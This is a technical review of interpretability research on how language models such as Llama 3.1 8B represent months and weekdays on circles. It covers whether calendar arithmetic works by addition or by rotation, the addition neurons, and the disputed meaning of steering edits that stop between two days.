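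Goodfire, an interpretability company that took part in the research, presents it to a wider audience in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. The post includes a demonstration in which readers can steer the answer to "What month is sixteen months after August?" In the main text, Goodfire treats steering as the proof that the network uses these circles. In a footnote, it says that the demonstration makes the circles many times larger than normal, and calls its account "compelling, but incomplete". The steering shows that enlarged circles can determine the answer, but it doesn't measure how much the model relies on them at their normal size.

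### A model where the same edit fails

Gemma 4 12B also arranges its results in a circle by last digit. Juan and colleagues saw this circle begin to form at layer 35 of 48 and become clear by layer 38. But when they steered the model with Fourier features, the intended value was the top answer in only about 5% of runs, which is close to chance. They tried several layers and token positions, so a poor choice of where to edit probably doesn't explain the failure.

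The edit could still have been too weak or too strong, because the useful range in Llama was narrow. A second experiment avoids this problem by swapping in values from real runs, which requires no scaling factor. In each model, Juan and colleagues trained a subspace to control the answer and sorted its directions by how closely they matched the Fourier features. In Llama 3.1 8B, swapping only the 11 best-matching directions had 84% of the effect of swapping the whole subspace. In Gemma, swapping the 11 best-matching directions had 23% of the full effect and swapping the other 11 had 7%, so the full effect appeared only when both sets were swapped together.

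## Do models answer calendar questions by rotating the calendar circle?

Feucht and colleagues argue that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about months by ordinary addition rather than by rotating a circle of twelve months. To find the month six months after August, they say, the model adds 6 and 8, gets 14, and then converts 14 to February. Researchers can change the model's answers by editing circular representations with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which would be strange if the model were rotating a twelve-month circle. The evidence for addition is strong, at least for months, but it comes from one model, and Feucht and colleagues don't explain how the model does the conversion.

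### Two routes from August to February

On the circle of months, an offset of six months is half a turn, which takes August's point to February's. Small networks trained on modular addition appear to use circles in roughly this way, and language models represent the months in a circle, so it was natural to guess that they also answer calendar questions by rotation.

Engels and colleagues leaned towards the view that models rotate the calendar circle. In Mistral 7B, they took the activations on the last token at layer 25 and subtracted everything that a regression could attribute to the start alone or to the offset alone. The remainder formed a clear circle in the order of the answers. They suggested that the late MLPs might produce the circle with the Clock or Pizza algorithm, but they didn't test this.

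The idea that models answer these questions by ordinary addition is just as old. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) tested Llama 2 on questions about months and suggested that the model might turn April into 4, add, reduce the result modulo 12 and turn it back into a month. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) found that such numbers may be available inside models. It studied attention heads that turn an item in a sequence into the next one, such as Monday into Tuesday. In Pythia 1.4B, the words "February" and "second" shared a feature with 2, 32 and 172. A probe trained only on numerals to read the last digit also gave the right digit for 94 of 102 other items, including months, number words and Roman numerals.

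Rotating around the calendar circle and adding month numbers give the same final answer, so the answer can't show which method a model uses, but the intermediate results differ. Two months after January and fourteen months after January are the same point on a twelve-step circle, but their sums are 3 and 15. A model that adds should keep these sums distinct until it converts them to a month.

### Training a subspace to hold one quantity

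To find these intermediate results, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, the method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in transformed coordinates. The researcher proposes an algorithm with variables for the start, the offset and the answer, then looks for a small subspace of the activation that holds one of these variables.

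Let R be a matrix whose k columns are unit vectors at right angles to one another. They span the subspace. If h₀ is the activation in the original run and h₁ the activation in a second run, the patched activation is

h = h₀ + R(Rᵀh₁ − Rᵀh₀)

This replaces the contents of the subspace and leaves everything else unchanged. Training adjusts R, but not the model, until the patched run gives the answer the algorithm predicts. In some versions of the method the learned matrix is called a rotation, but it rotates the coordinate axes, not a point on the calendar circle.

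Suppose the original prompt asks for one month after July and the second prompt asks for three months after January. Each quantity leads to a different prediction:

| Quantity swapped in | Question the model should now answer | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | One month after January | February |
| Offset | Three months after July | October |
| Answer | Three months after January | April |

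Feucht and colleagues trained a separate subspace for each quantity, task and layer, always on the last token of the prompt. They used 3,584 pairs of prompts for training and 512 others for testing, all drawn from questions that Llama 3.1 8B answers correctly. The subspaces had up to 8 dimensions for weekdays and months, and up to 16 for hours and addition. At layer 18, the best ones reached these interchange intervention accuracies:

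| Task | Start, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

For addition, the start and the offset are simply the two numbers in the sum.

On the calendar tasks, researchers can change the start and the offset separately just before layer 18's MLP. Just after it, the accuracy for the starting month drops by about 80 percentage points, and the answer becomes available. The simplest explanation is that this MLP combines the start and the offset. In a cruder experiment, Feucht and colleagues replaced the whole activation on the last token at layer 15 with one from another prompt. The model kept its own starting day but used the other prompt's offset 81% of the time. The offset therefore seems to reach the last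 token first, and the start follows by layer 18.

The low accuracies for the two numbers in plain additions suggest that the model has already begun to mix them before this MLP. The four tasks may share more of the end of the calculation than of the beginning.

Trained subspaces can rely on routes that the model doesn't normally use, and Feucht and colleagues chose the subspace sizes by their test results, so the figures may be slightly inflated. The results suggest where to look, but they don't distinguish rotation from addition, because both predict April when the answer to the second prompt replaces the answer to the first.

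### An answer without a circle

If the model rotated a calendar circle to get its answer, the answer should lie on such a circle as soon as it exists. Feucht and colleagues tested this by fitting circular probes. On the token for the starting day or month, they found the circle throughout the layers. On the last token, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the answer was already present and could be swapped after layer 18.

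This evidence is weaker than it looks because their probe, like the original circular probe, used only the top five principal components of the activation. Engels and colleagues also found no obvious circle for the answer in the top components of Mistral's last-token activations. The circle appeared only after they subtracted the effects of the start and the offset. A circle at layer 18 in Llama 3.1 8B could be hidden in the same way, and repeating the subtraction there would be a fairer test.

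### Swapping sums between months and additions

A more direct test is to move the supposed sum into a different kind of question. Feucht and colleagues combined the answer subspaces for months and addition, then copied the combined subspace's contents from a question about months into an unrelated addition problem. If the model works out "six months after August" as 6 + 8, the addition problem should give 14.

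At layer 18, the swap produced the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. It never made the model output a month. Questions with the same answer but different sums also produced different numbers. For example, sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September, but the additions that received activations from those questions gave 9 and 21. A twelve-step circle can't represent this difference, because 9 and 21 have the same position on it.

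The periods of the circles help explain the answers that are 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. All six periods that Feucht and colleagues found in the model's sums (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) divide 100 exactly, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle, and the model must use other information to distinguish them. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds in calendar questions, which never require them. Counting these answers as successes is reasonable for testing whether the activation holds the sum on its circles, but it makes the swap look more exact than it is.

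The opposite swap tests whether the model uses the sum to find the month, which the sum's presence alone doesn't prove. Feucht and colleagues took the sum from an addition such as 6 + 8 and put it into a question about months, weekdays or hours. At layer 18, the model gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time on each task. For months, it did about as well as on ordinary questions with the same range of sums. As the sums got larger, it also began to make much the same mistakes as in unedited runs, which suggests that the model processes a borrowed sum in the same later steps as its own.

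In the weekday and month tasks, the model didn't just repeat the borrowed number. This is harder to check in the hours task, where copying the number and converting it to an hour often give the same token. For example, a sum of 14 should lead to 14:00. Only sums of 24 or more can distinguish copying from conversion.

The best evidence for the addition account is that swaps work in both directions. Months can supply numbers to an addition, and an addition can supply months to a calendar question. Neither swap would be expected to work if the model used only a twelve-step circle.

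### Errors after December

A circle has no beginning or end, so going from November to February should be no harder than going from March to June. But Llama 3.1 8B is much less accurate when the answer lies beyond the end of the cycle. Feucht and colleagues tested offsets up to twice the length of the cycle, with January as 1, Monday as 1 and midnight as 0, and grouped the results by the sum:

| Task | Sum in the first cycle | Sum in the second cycle | Sum in the third cycle |
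|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 68% | 31% |
| Weekdays | 95% | 88% | 25% |
| Hours | 100% | 81% | 18% |

On questions about months, accuracy is 100% when the sum is 12 or less and 55% when it is greater than 12. Feucht and colleagues take this as a sign that the model treats January as a starting point even though it stores the months in a circle.

Questions with larger sums also tend to have larger offsets, which could make them harder for other reasons. Limiting the comparison to offsets of twelve months or less removes part of this difference. The model gets 118 of the remaining 144 questions right. Since it makes no mistakes on the 66 that don't wrap around, it must get 52 of the other 78 right, or 67%. This gap of 33 percentage points is smaller than before but still large.

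Engels and colleagues tested the same 144 combinations of month and offset on two other models and listed the mistakes, so the same count is possible for them:

| Model | No wrap-around, 66 questions | Wrap-around, 78 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 91% | 83% |

Their wording was different, and they compared only the scores of month names, which is a more lenient test. Even so, Llama 3 8B made only one mistake, so a closely related model can answer questions that run past December almost without error. It might do so by rotating a circle, or by adding and then converting the sum more reliably. Wrap-around errors are consistent with the addition account, but they are poor evidence for it without the swaps.

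The swaps also help to locate the errors. For example, Llama 3.1 8B gives the wrong answer when asked which month is twenty months after October. When Feucht and colleagues moved the activations from wrongly answered questions like this into addition problems, the model still output the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of cases, about the same rate as for all questions about months. So for many of its mistakes, the model seems to reach the right sum but fail to convert it into the right month.

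Llama 3.1 8B may do that step using learned associations between numbers and months, much as people know that month 8 is August. It may have learned these less well for numbers such as 30 that rarely stand for a month. It probably isn't using a general ability to find remainders, because it does worse when asked explicitly for a sum modulo 7, 12 or 24, even with sums in the same range.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes further training to correct the model's errors in month arithmetic, using a small set of added weights and questions with sums up to 96. The only training target was the correct month, yet the layer-18 circles for the base-ten periods became sharper. Those for other periods between 2 and 60, including 12, did not. If the model did month arithmetic on a twelve-step circle at this layer, practice should have strengthened that circle. The sharpening also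 suggests that some of the original errors, especially for large sums, came from an imprecise sum rather than from converting the sum to a month.

### The 28 addition neurons

To find out which parts of the layer-18 MLP do the adding, Feucht and colleagues looked at what each neuron writes into the activation. If a neuron's output direction is d, and R is the answer subspace for a task, its score is

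‖Rᵀd‖ / ‖d‖

A score of 1 means the neuron writes only into the answer subspace, and a score of 0 means it doesn't write there at all. They picked a cut-off of 0.4 by eye. For addition, 28 neurons scored above the cut-off, about 0.2% of the MLP's neurons. The count was 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these neurons were among the 28 for addition.

Each neuron's activity rises and falls as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and the neuron writes into the plane of the circle with the same period. Feucht and colleagues chose the neurons by their overlap with trained subspaces, not by their period, so the selection did not require this pattern.

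They then set neurons to zero or reversed the sign of their activity. The calendar results below are for offsets within one cycle.

| Task | No edit | 28 neurons removed | Only the 28 kept in this MLP | Signs reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 20% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 15% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 16% | 4% |

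Removing the 28 neurons cuts accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the others in the same MLP cuts it only to 86%. The second result is a control, showing that the damage doesn't come from deleting just any 28 neurons. Every other layer is still intact, so the 86% doesn't mean that the 28 neurons can add by themselves. Most of the lost accuracy is on sums of two large numbers, and Feucht and colleagues suspect that their cut-off missed some neurons with long periods.

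Without these neurons, the model still gets between 37% and 51% of questions right on the calendar tasks, far above chance, so other parts of the model must be able to produce many of the answers. Removing the neurons also lowers accuracy when the question is worded differently, for example from 51% to 34% on a question about the month of someone's birthday.

Reversing the signs does more damage than removing the neurons. It rotates each group's combined output by 180° on its circle. This is a shift of five steps for the period of 10, a swap of odd and even for the period of 2, and a shift of two and a half steps for the period of 5, which matches no whole number. Reversal replaces the neurons' evidence for the right sum with evidence for wrong ones, whereas removal only takes that evidence away.

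In the hours task, one neuron in the period-5 group has two weighted sums. One responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other responds when the offset is one more than a multiple of five. The MLP multiplies the two sums, and a question such as "six hours after 15:00" activates both. Other neurons in the group cover other combinations. For four hours after 18:00, the outputs of each group add up to an arrow that points roughly to 22 on that group's circle. Goodfire describes this as several small additions in parallel. For 6 + 8, the remainder is 0 on the circle with period 2 and 4 on the circles with periods 5 and 10, and 14 fits all three.

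The model may therefore answer calendar questions with circular arithmetic on the circles it uses for ordinary numbers. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) calls this surprising, since the model also has dedicated circles for months, weekdays and hours. Goodfire suggests that training encourages reuse because a model has a limited number of parameters. This explanation is plausible, but these experiments don't test it.

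Two of the 28 neurons respond to parity, one when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers make an even sum. They write in opposite directions. When Feucht and colleagues removed only these two neurons, probability in the months task moved from the correct answer to the months on either side of it. A parity signal should prevent this confusion, because neighbouring sums always differ in parity.

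The even neuron also belongs to the group for weekdays, although parity makes no sense on a seven-step circle, where sums of 3 and 10 lead to the same day. A neuron that tracks whether the sum is even is useful for weekdays only if the model represents the sum before reducing it to a day.

### How the model numbers the weekdays

August is the eighth month in every written date, but days of the week have no standard numbers, since some calendars begin with Monday and others with Sunday. Gould and colleagues had already found that their probe for the last digit gave the wrong value for Friday, Saturday and Sunday, and that the features that let them change one month into another didn't work for days of the week.

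In Llama 3.1 8B, the results for weekdays are regular but shifted. When Feucht and colleagues moved activations from weekday questions into additions, the answers were 4 higher than expected. For example, with Monday as 1, a weekday question with a sum of 6 produced 10. They therefore set Monday to 5 for the opposite swap, from additions into weekday questions, and this predicted the model's behaviour fairly well. They chose the shift after seeing some of the data, but choosing a shift couldn't create a consistent pattern from random answers. The model's output vectors also offer some support for the shift. The vector for Tuesday is most similar to the one for 16, and the vector for Wednesday to the one for 17. With Monday as 5, Tuesday and Wednesday are 6 and 7, the last digits of 16 and 17.

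For phase steering, however, Feucht and colleagues counted Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They say they have no good explanation for this and call the situation "messy".

The two numberings may be less contradictory than they seem. If Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10, Sunday is 11, the next Monday is 12, and so on up to 16 for Friday. The weekday steering changed only the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, and on these circles the numbers 0 to 6 have the same positions as 10 to 16. Steering the model to 0 therefore also steers it to 10, which is Saturday under the first numbering. The other six days match as well. With Monday as 5, the sums in the 98 weekday questions run from 6 to 25, and nearly half of them lie between 10 and 16, so a number in that range would often be a plausible reading of the edited circles.

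This would explain why Saturday worked best as 0. It doesn't explain why the model would count Monday as 5, and some questions have sums of 17 or more, for which the edited circles could point to a different day. Editing the slower circles as well could test the idea. If it is right, the model should answer Monday when the sum is set to 5 and Thursday when it is set to 15.

The case for ordinary addition remains weaker for weekdays than for months until someone settles which number each day stands for, because researchers have so far had to infer the numbering from the results. Removing the neurons still cuts accuracy on weekdays from 92% to 41%.

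### Why the circle edits worked anyway

Engels and colleagues changed the answers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B by moving the start on its circle. This is compatible with Llama 3.1 8B not adding on the calendar circle, because the two results concern different steps. The circle edits act on the start's own token in the early layers, before the model has combined the start with the offset. Any procedure needs the starting day, and the circle can supply it. Gupta and colleagues write that models can represent such concepts circularly "even when the model does not use that circle to perform the computation".

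Moving Monday's point to Thursday's in the prompt "two days from Monday is" should therefore give Saturday whether the model rotates or adds. For example, a model that adds and represents Monday as 5 would represent Thursday as 8, so after the change it would compute 8 + 2 = 10, its number for Saturday.

The details of the edit do give some evidence about the intermediate steps. The mean ablation would have removed any separate number that the Monday token carried alongside its circle. The edit still worked in the early layers, so later layers must be able to get the starting day from the plane alone. If those models also add ordinary numbers, they have to convert a position on the calendar circle into a number somewhere before the addition.

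The timing is compatible too. Engels and colleagues estimated that the answer forms on the last token around layers 20 to 25. In Llama 3.1 8B, the sum is available after layer 18, and the answer's calendar circle becomes readable at layers 22 to 25. The circle of answers that Engels and colleagues saw in Mistral could therefore have been converted from a sum rather than produced by a rotation. But they studied other models, and Feucht and colleagues warn against assuming that the mechanism they found exists outside Llama 3.1 8B.

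Feucht and colleagues also studied only questions that count forwards. The model might work differently when it has to subtract, as in "what month is four months before July?", or compare two dates, as in how many months lie between July and September. They also didn't study how 14 becomes February, so a calendar circle could still play a part in that last step.

An experiment on Llama 3.1 8B could connect the two lines of work. For "four months after October", a researcher would move the starting month's point on its circle from October to December, then swap the answer subspace at layer 18 into a plain addition. If the model converts the edited position to a number and adds, the output should be 16. If it has already reduced the result to a position on the circle of months, that position would be the same for 16 and 4.

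## What happens when an edit stops between two days?

Half a step from Monday towards Tuesday is a turn of about 26°, which ends at a point that corresponds to neither day. The point might represent something meaningful, such as midnight between the two days or uncertainty about which day it is. It might also lie in a gap where the model's activations rarely fall.

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about what happens in Llama 3.1 8B when an edit stops between two days. In May, one reported that probability passed smoothly from day to day as an edit at a late layer moved round the circle. In October, the other reported that edits at an early layer changed the output in steps, and that the positions between days represented neither time of day nor uncertainty. Both results can be right, because the output can change smoothly even if there is no meaningful state between two days. On present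 evidence, the weekday circle looks more like seven separate positions than a continuous scale.

### "Very early" and "very late"

The idea of a continuous circle comes from a small experiment by Engels and colleagues. In most of their plots, the days clustered at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbours. To test whether Mistral 7B could represent points between days, they combined "very early" or "very late" with each day of the week. They then projected the layer-30 activations for these phrases into the plane where the plain day names form a circle. "Very early" moved each day towards the day before, and "very late" moved it towards the day after. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

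They concluded that Mistral can map intermediate quantities to their expected place on the circle. But they only plotted the activations and didn't edit them, so the experiment can't show whether Mistral uses the shifts. They also didn't report the size of the shifts in degrees or test whether phrases unrelated to time move the points just as far. Their sweep of angles and radii doesn't help here, because it recorded only the top answer, which has to switch somewhere between two days on either view.

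### Following the curve at layer 28

The May paper, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, by Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, did edit the positions between days. The researchers worked on the last token of questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?", so their circle represents the answer and not the start. They built the path in four steps:

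1. Record the layer-28 activations for all 49 questions and reduce them to 64 principal components.
2. Group the activations by correct answer and average each group. Two days after Monday and three days after Sunday both count as Wednesday.
3. Fit a closed cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes exactly through the seven averages and joins up with itself.
4. For each pair of days, mark 50 points along the curve from one to the other, and insert each point into runs on 16 randomly chosen prompts.

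For comparison, Wurgaft and colleagues also moved in a straight line between the same two averages. On the curved path, probability passed through the days in order, from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. On the straight path, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, which they call "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight paths, tokens unrelated to weekdays received more probability than any single day. In Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, readers can drag a slider from Monday to Friday along either path.

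A straight path between distant days passes through the inside of the ring. If distance from the centre reflects how strongly the model represents a day, no day should be strongly favoured there, and a token that isn't a day could easily score highest.

The curved edit changed only the 64 components and kept the rest of each prompt's activation, while the straight edit replaced the whole activation. Some of the damage on the straight path could therefore come from overwriting more of the activation. The published paths are also averages over 16 prompts, so they would look gradual even if each prompt switched abruptly at a slightly different point.

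### Comparing the activations with the outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues wanted to know whether the model's outputs have the same shape as its activations. For each answer, they averaged the output probabilities, with one entry for each day and one for all other tokens. They then took square roots and fitted a second closed curve. The square roots turn ordinary distance into a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, the Hellinger distance:

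d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

The outputs also form a ring. When the answer is Friday, the model puts most of the probability on Friday and much of the rest on Thursday and Saturday, so the outputs for neighbouring days are slightly more alike than those for distant days.

They then measured how well distances in activation space matched distances along the output curve. They also scored how natural the outputs were during each edit by summing the distance from the model's output to the output curve at all 50 points. This score uses a related measure, the Bhattacharyya distance, −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), and lower scores mean more natural outputs. Besides weekdays and months, they tested questions about letters of the alphabet and people's ages, which lie on open curves.

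| Task | Distance correlation, along the curve | Distance correlation, straight lines | Naturalness score, curved path | Naturalness score, straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On a flat circle, straight-line distances would have a correlation of about 0.98 with distances around the edge. The correlation of 0.89 for weekdays suggests that the ring bends through more than two dimensions, and the correlation of 0.53 for months suggests a more complicated shape.

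The correlation of 0.99 is weak evidence about the space between days. It involves no edits, and interpolation determines the shape of both curves between the averages. Any two rings with the same seven days in the same order and similar spacing would have a high correlation.

The naturalness scores, which do come from edits, clearly favour the curved path. For weekdays, though, both paths stay close to the output curve at most points. Over 50 points, the scores average about 0.007 per point for the curved path and 0.019 for the straight one. By comparison, an output split evenly between two days is 0.35 away from one that puts all its probability on either day. The straight path probably strays from the output curve at a few points in the middle and stays close to it elsewhere.

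Halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, the output curve is a blend of the two days' typical outputs. An edit that stops there gets a good score for being "natural" if the edited model divides its probability between the two days, even if no real question produces that output.

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They picked 20 target outputs along the output curve and, starting from a straight line, searched for activations that would produce them. The search didn't use the activation curve, but the path it found was fairly close to that curve. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the path scored 0.77 for weekdays and 0.75 for months, while straight lines scored 0.42 and 0.32. This is better evidence that the ring's curvature matters at layer 28, because the search could have found a completely different path.

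A later paper, *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the fitted curve isn't the only path that works well. The researchers repeated the four tasks at the same layer with a path learned from differences between outputs, without labelling each prompt's answer or specifying that the days form a loop. The learned path's naturalness score beat the baselines by a factor of 12 on weekdays and 2.4 on months, but it did worse on letters and ages. The researchers claim only that a smooth approximation is useful for steering, and explicitly not that a true smooth surface exists in the model, because their data are finite and clustered.

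### Random points on the ring

Positions between days don't generally make the model produce nonsense. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAxBench*, fitted the same kind of closed curve and picked points on it at random, so almost every point fell between two days. They blended each point into the model's activations while it responded to an unrelated instruction. Another language model then judged whether the text mentioned days of the week, read fluently, followed the instruction and covered a variety of days. The combined score runs from 0 to 2:

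| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on the closed curve | 1.71 | 1.93 | 1.73 |
| Closed curve fitted with some days missing | 1.69 | 1.84 | 1.64 |
| Points from a flat subspace, best method | 1.81 | 1.84 | 1.72 |
| Asking for days in the prompt | 1.86 | 1.87 | 1.80 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, edited at layer 19, points on the curve scored slightly worse than points from a flat region around the average of all the days. Leaving out some days before fitting the curve hardly changed the score. The benchmark counts any mention of a day, so a point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday succeeds if the text mentions either one. These results fit a continuous ring and seven separate positions equally well.

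### Steps at layer 2

In the October paper, Gupta and colleagues set out two conditions for positions between days to be part of the model's representation. Ordinary text should sometimes produce those positions, and they should affect later processing in a way that fits an intermediate meaning.

The researchers began with 20 sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train.", each written once for each day of the week. At layer 2, they moved the representation of the day's token round a closed curve in equal steps, and they measured the effect at the full stop. They avoided calendar questions at first because these push the model to name a day, which could make a continuous representation look discrete. The seven day names receive 74% of the probability at the answer position in a calendar question, but only 2% at the full stop in these sentences.

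Equal steps barely changed the output near each day but changed it a lot between days. The same pattern appeared in the activations of later layers and grew stronger with depth, from layer 3 to layer 31. An edit at layer 28 gave a much smoother response.

They also calculated how much a tiny change to the layer-2 activation would alter a late layer. This sensitivity was low along the seven spokes mentioned earlier, one through each day. The next table shows how many times more sensitive each model was between days than at the days themselves. A value of 1 means no difference.

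| Direction of the tiny change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction outside the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The difference in sensitivity between the gaps and the days is large only for movement round the ring. That is enough to explain the steps, but it doesn't by itself show that activations from real text rarely fall in the gaps, because any system that sorts positions into seven categories will be most sensitive to movement across the borders between them. The argument that they rarely fall there relies on earlier studies, which found that activations from real text tend to lie where small changes in any direction have little effect. When changes in all directions are measured, the gaps are 30% more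 sensitive than the days in Mistral, 12% more in Llama and only 1% more in GPT-2 XL. The evidence for seven states is therefore strongest in Mistral and weak in GPT-2 XL.

Moving from Tuesday to Wednesday changes the scores of the words "Tuesday" and "Wednesday", and this alone might have produced the seven steps. To check, Gupta and colleagues removed 14 weekday tokens from the output before measuring the change. The effect shrank considerably, but the seven peaks remained. The tokens that followed the sevenfold pattern most closely were unrelated to weekdays, and their output vectors were no more similar to those of the day names than the vectors of random tokens were.

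### Is time of day between the days?

A half step between two days would most obviously mean a time of day. To test this, Gupta and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." and recorded the activation on the day's token. The activations varied most along a direction that followed the clock time. The weekday circle lay in the next two directions of greatest variation, almost at right angles to the first. When the activations were averaged for each hour, 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle.

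In the remaining 0.2%, early times moved a day towards the previous one and late times towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had described. But the largest shift was 6.3°, while neighbouring days are between 44° and 60° apart. If the circle represented time continuously, with noon at the centre of each day, times near midnight should be shifted by 22° to 30°. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", moved the days by similar amounts, so the small shifts may not be about time.

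Even a small shift could matter if later layers use it. To find out, Gupta and colleagues took unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the average hour the model predicted, counting 625 ways of writing a time. They then edited the day's token in three ways, with all three edits equally long:

| Edit to the day's token | Change in the predicted hour |
|---|---|
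| Up to half a step round the ring | less than 0.02 hours |
| In a random direction at right angles to the ring | less than 0.03 hours |
| From late towards early times, off the ring | −1.8 hours |
| From early towards late times, off the ring | +1.1 hours |

To get the direction in the last two rows, the researchers took the difference between activations for late and early times and removed the part that ran along the ring. The result held for all 12 sentence openings. Moving halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by about a minute at most, even though it moved the point several times further round the ring than any time phrase had. Llama clearly stores information about the hour on the day's token, but not along the ring.

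This is strong evidence that a half step doesn't mean "twelve hours later" in Llama 3.1 8B. Gupta and colleagues didn't run the test on Mistral, where Engels and colleagues first saw the shifts. They also asked only about clock times, and a model could conceivably use a late-Monday position for something else, such as working out that "a few hours later" is Tuesday.

### Is uncertainty between the days?

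A point between Monday and Tuesday might instead mean "Monday or Tuesday", which would fit well with the smooth transfer of probability at layer 28. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." They varied the two days, their order and how strongly the sentence favoured one of them, and recorded the layer-28 activation at the full stop.

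As the sentences became more evenly balanced between two days, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring. At an even split, they were 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence gave one day as certain, but no further from the nearest day's spoke. When a sentence favoured the other of the two days, 76% to 95% of activations lined up with that day's spoke. Five other sets of wordings, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern.

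At an even split between two days, some activations cluster on one day's spoke and the rest on the other's. Their average falls in the gap between the spokes, although few of the individual points do. Averaging would therefore have hidden the fact that neither cluster had moved around the ring. The researchers had to separate the clusters to see this.

The evidence is clearest for days two or three steps apart. The spokes for neighbouring days are so close together that the clusters don't separate cleanly. This is a weakness because an edit that stops half a step after Monday lands between two neighbouring days.

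Wurgaft and colleagues found a compatible result in a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. They grouped weekday questions by offset, from 1–5 days up to 16–20 days. The model was less certain about larger offsets, and each group formed its own ring, with the rings arranged in a curved, cylinder-like shape. Moving around a ring still shifted probability from one day to the next in order, but the probability was spread more widely across days on the rings for larger offsets. In both studies, uncertainty changes which ring or radius a point is on, but not where it lies between two days.

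### Do activations from ordinary text fall in the gaps?

Gupta and colleagues also looked for anything else that might occupy the gaps. They took 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in a day of the week, and recorded Llama's layer-28 activations at the day's token. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the ring and examined the rest.

Activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days, so the gaps between days initially appeared full. But the preceding text might cause this scatter either by rotating a day towards its neighbour or by pushing all seven days in the same direction, which would leave their arrangement intact.

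To tell these apart, the researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the seven days in turn. They then subtracted the average of the seven activations, which removes any shift that all the days share. The scatter fell to 0.23 of the radius, and the points formed seven distinct clusters. Subtracting an average wouldn't have undone the effect of the context if it had rotated the days around the ring.

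The result shows that no common kind of text systematically rotates the days. It doesn't show how later layers treat a Tuesday that the context has shifted towards Wednesday's usual position, because those layers receive the activation without the subtraction. Every excerpt ended in the name of a day, so the test couldn't show whether other words, such as "weekend", lie in the gaps between days.

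### Why a late edit is smooth and an early one isn't

Gupta and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the layers where the edits are made. Layer 28 is close to the output, so moving an activation there changes the scores of the day names fairly directly. After an edit at layer 2, many later layers can amplify some differences and suppress others.

A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose only Tuesday and Wednesday matter, and Tuesday's lead in logits falls steadily as the edit moves a fraction t of the way to Wednesday:

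lead = D(1 − 2t)

probability of Wednesday = 1 / (1 + e^lead)

If D is 4, Wednesday's probability is 31% when the edit is 40% of the way along and 69% when it is 60% of the way, so the change looks smooth. If later layers multiply the lead by five, so that D is 20, the probabilities at those two points are 2% and 98%, and the change looks like a step. At the midpoint, the probability is 50% in both cases.

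This toy model has only two answers and nothing between them, yet with a small D it produces the same kind of gradual transfer that Wurgaft and colleagues observed. Their result therefore shows that the curve is a good route for steering the output, but not that the language model represents intermediate days. They acknowledge a related limitation, which is that all their experiments control the output directly and none changes an intermediate quantity that the model later uses.

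The two teams' different prompts might also have explained the results, so Gupta and colleagues repeated their tests on the calendar questions from the May paper. Editing the starting day at layer 2 again gave steps, and editing the last token at layer 28 again gave a smooth change. The ring was 3.56 times as sensitive between days as at the days themselves, close to the 3.71 for ordinary sentences.

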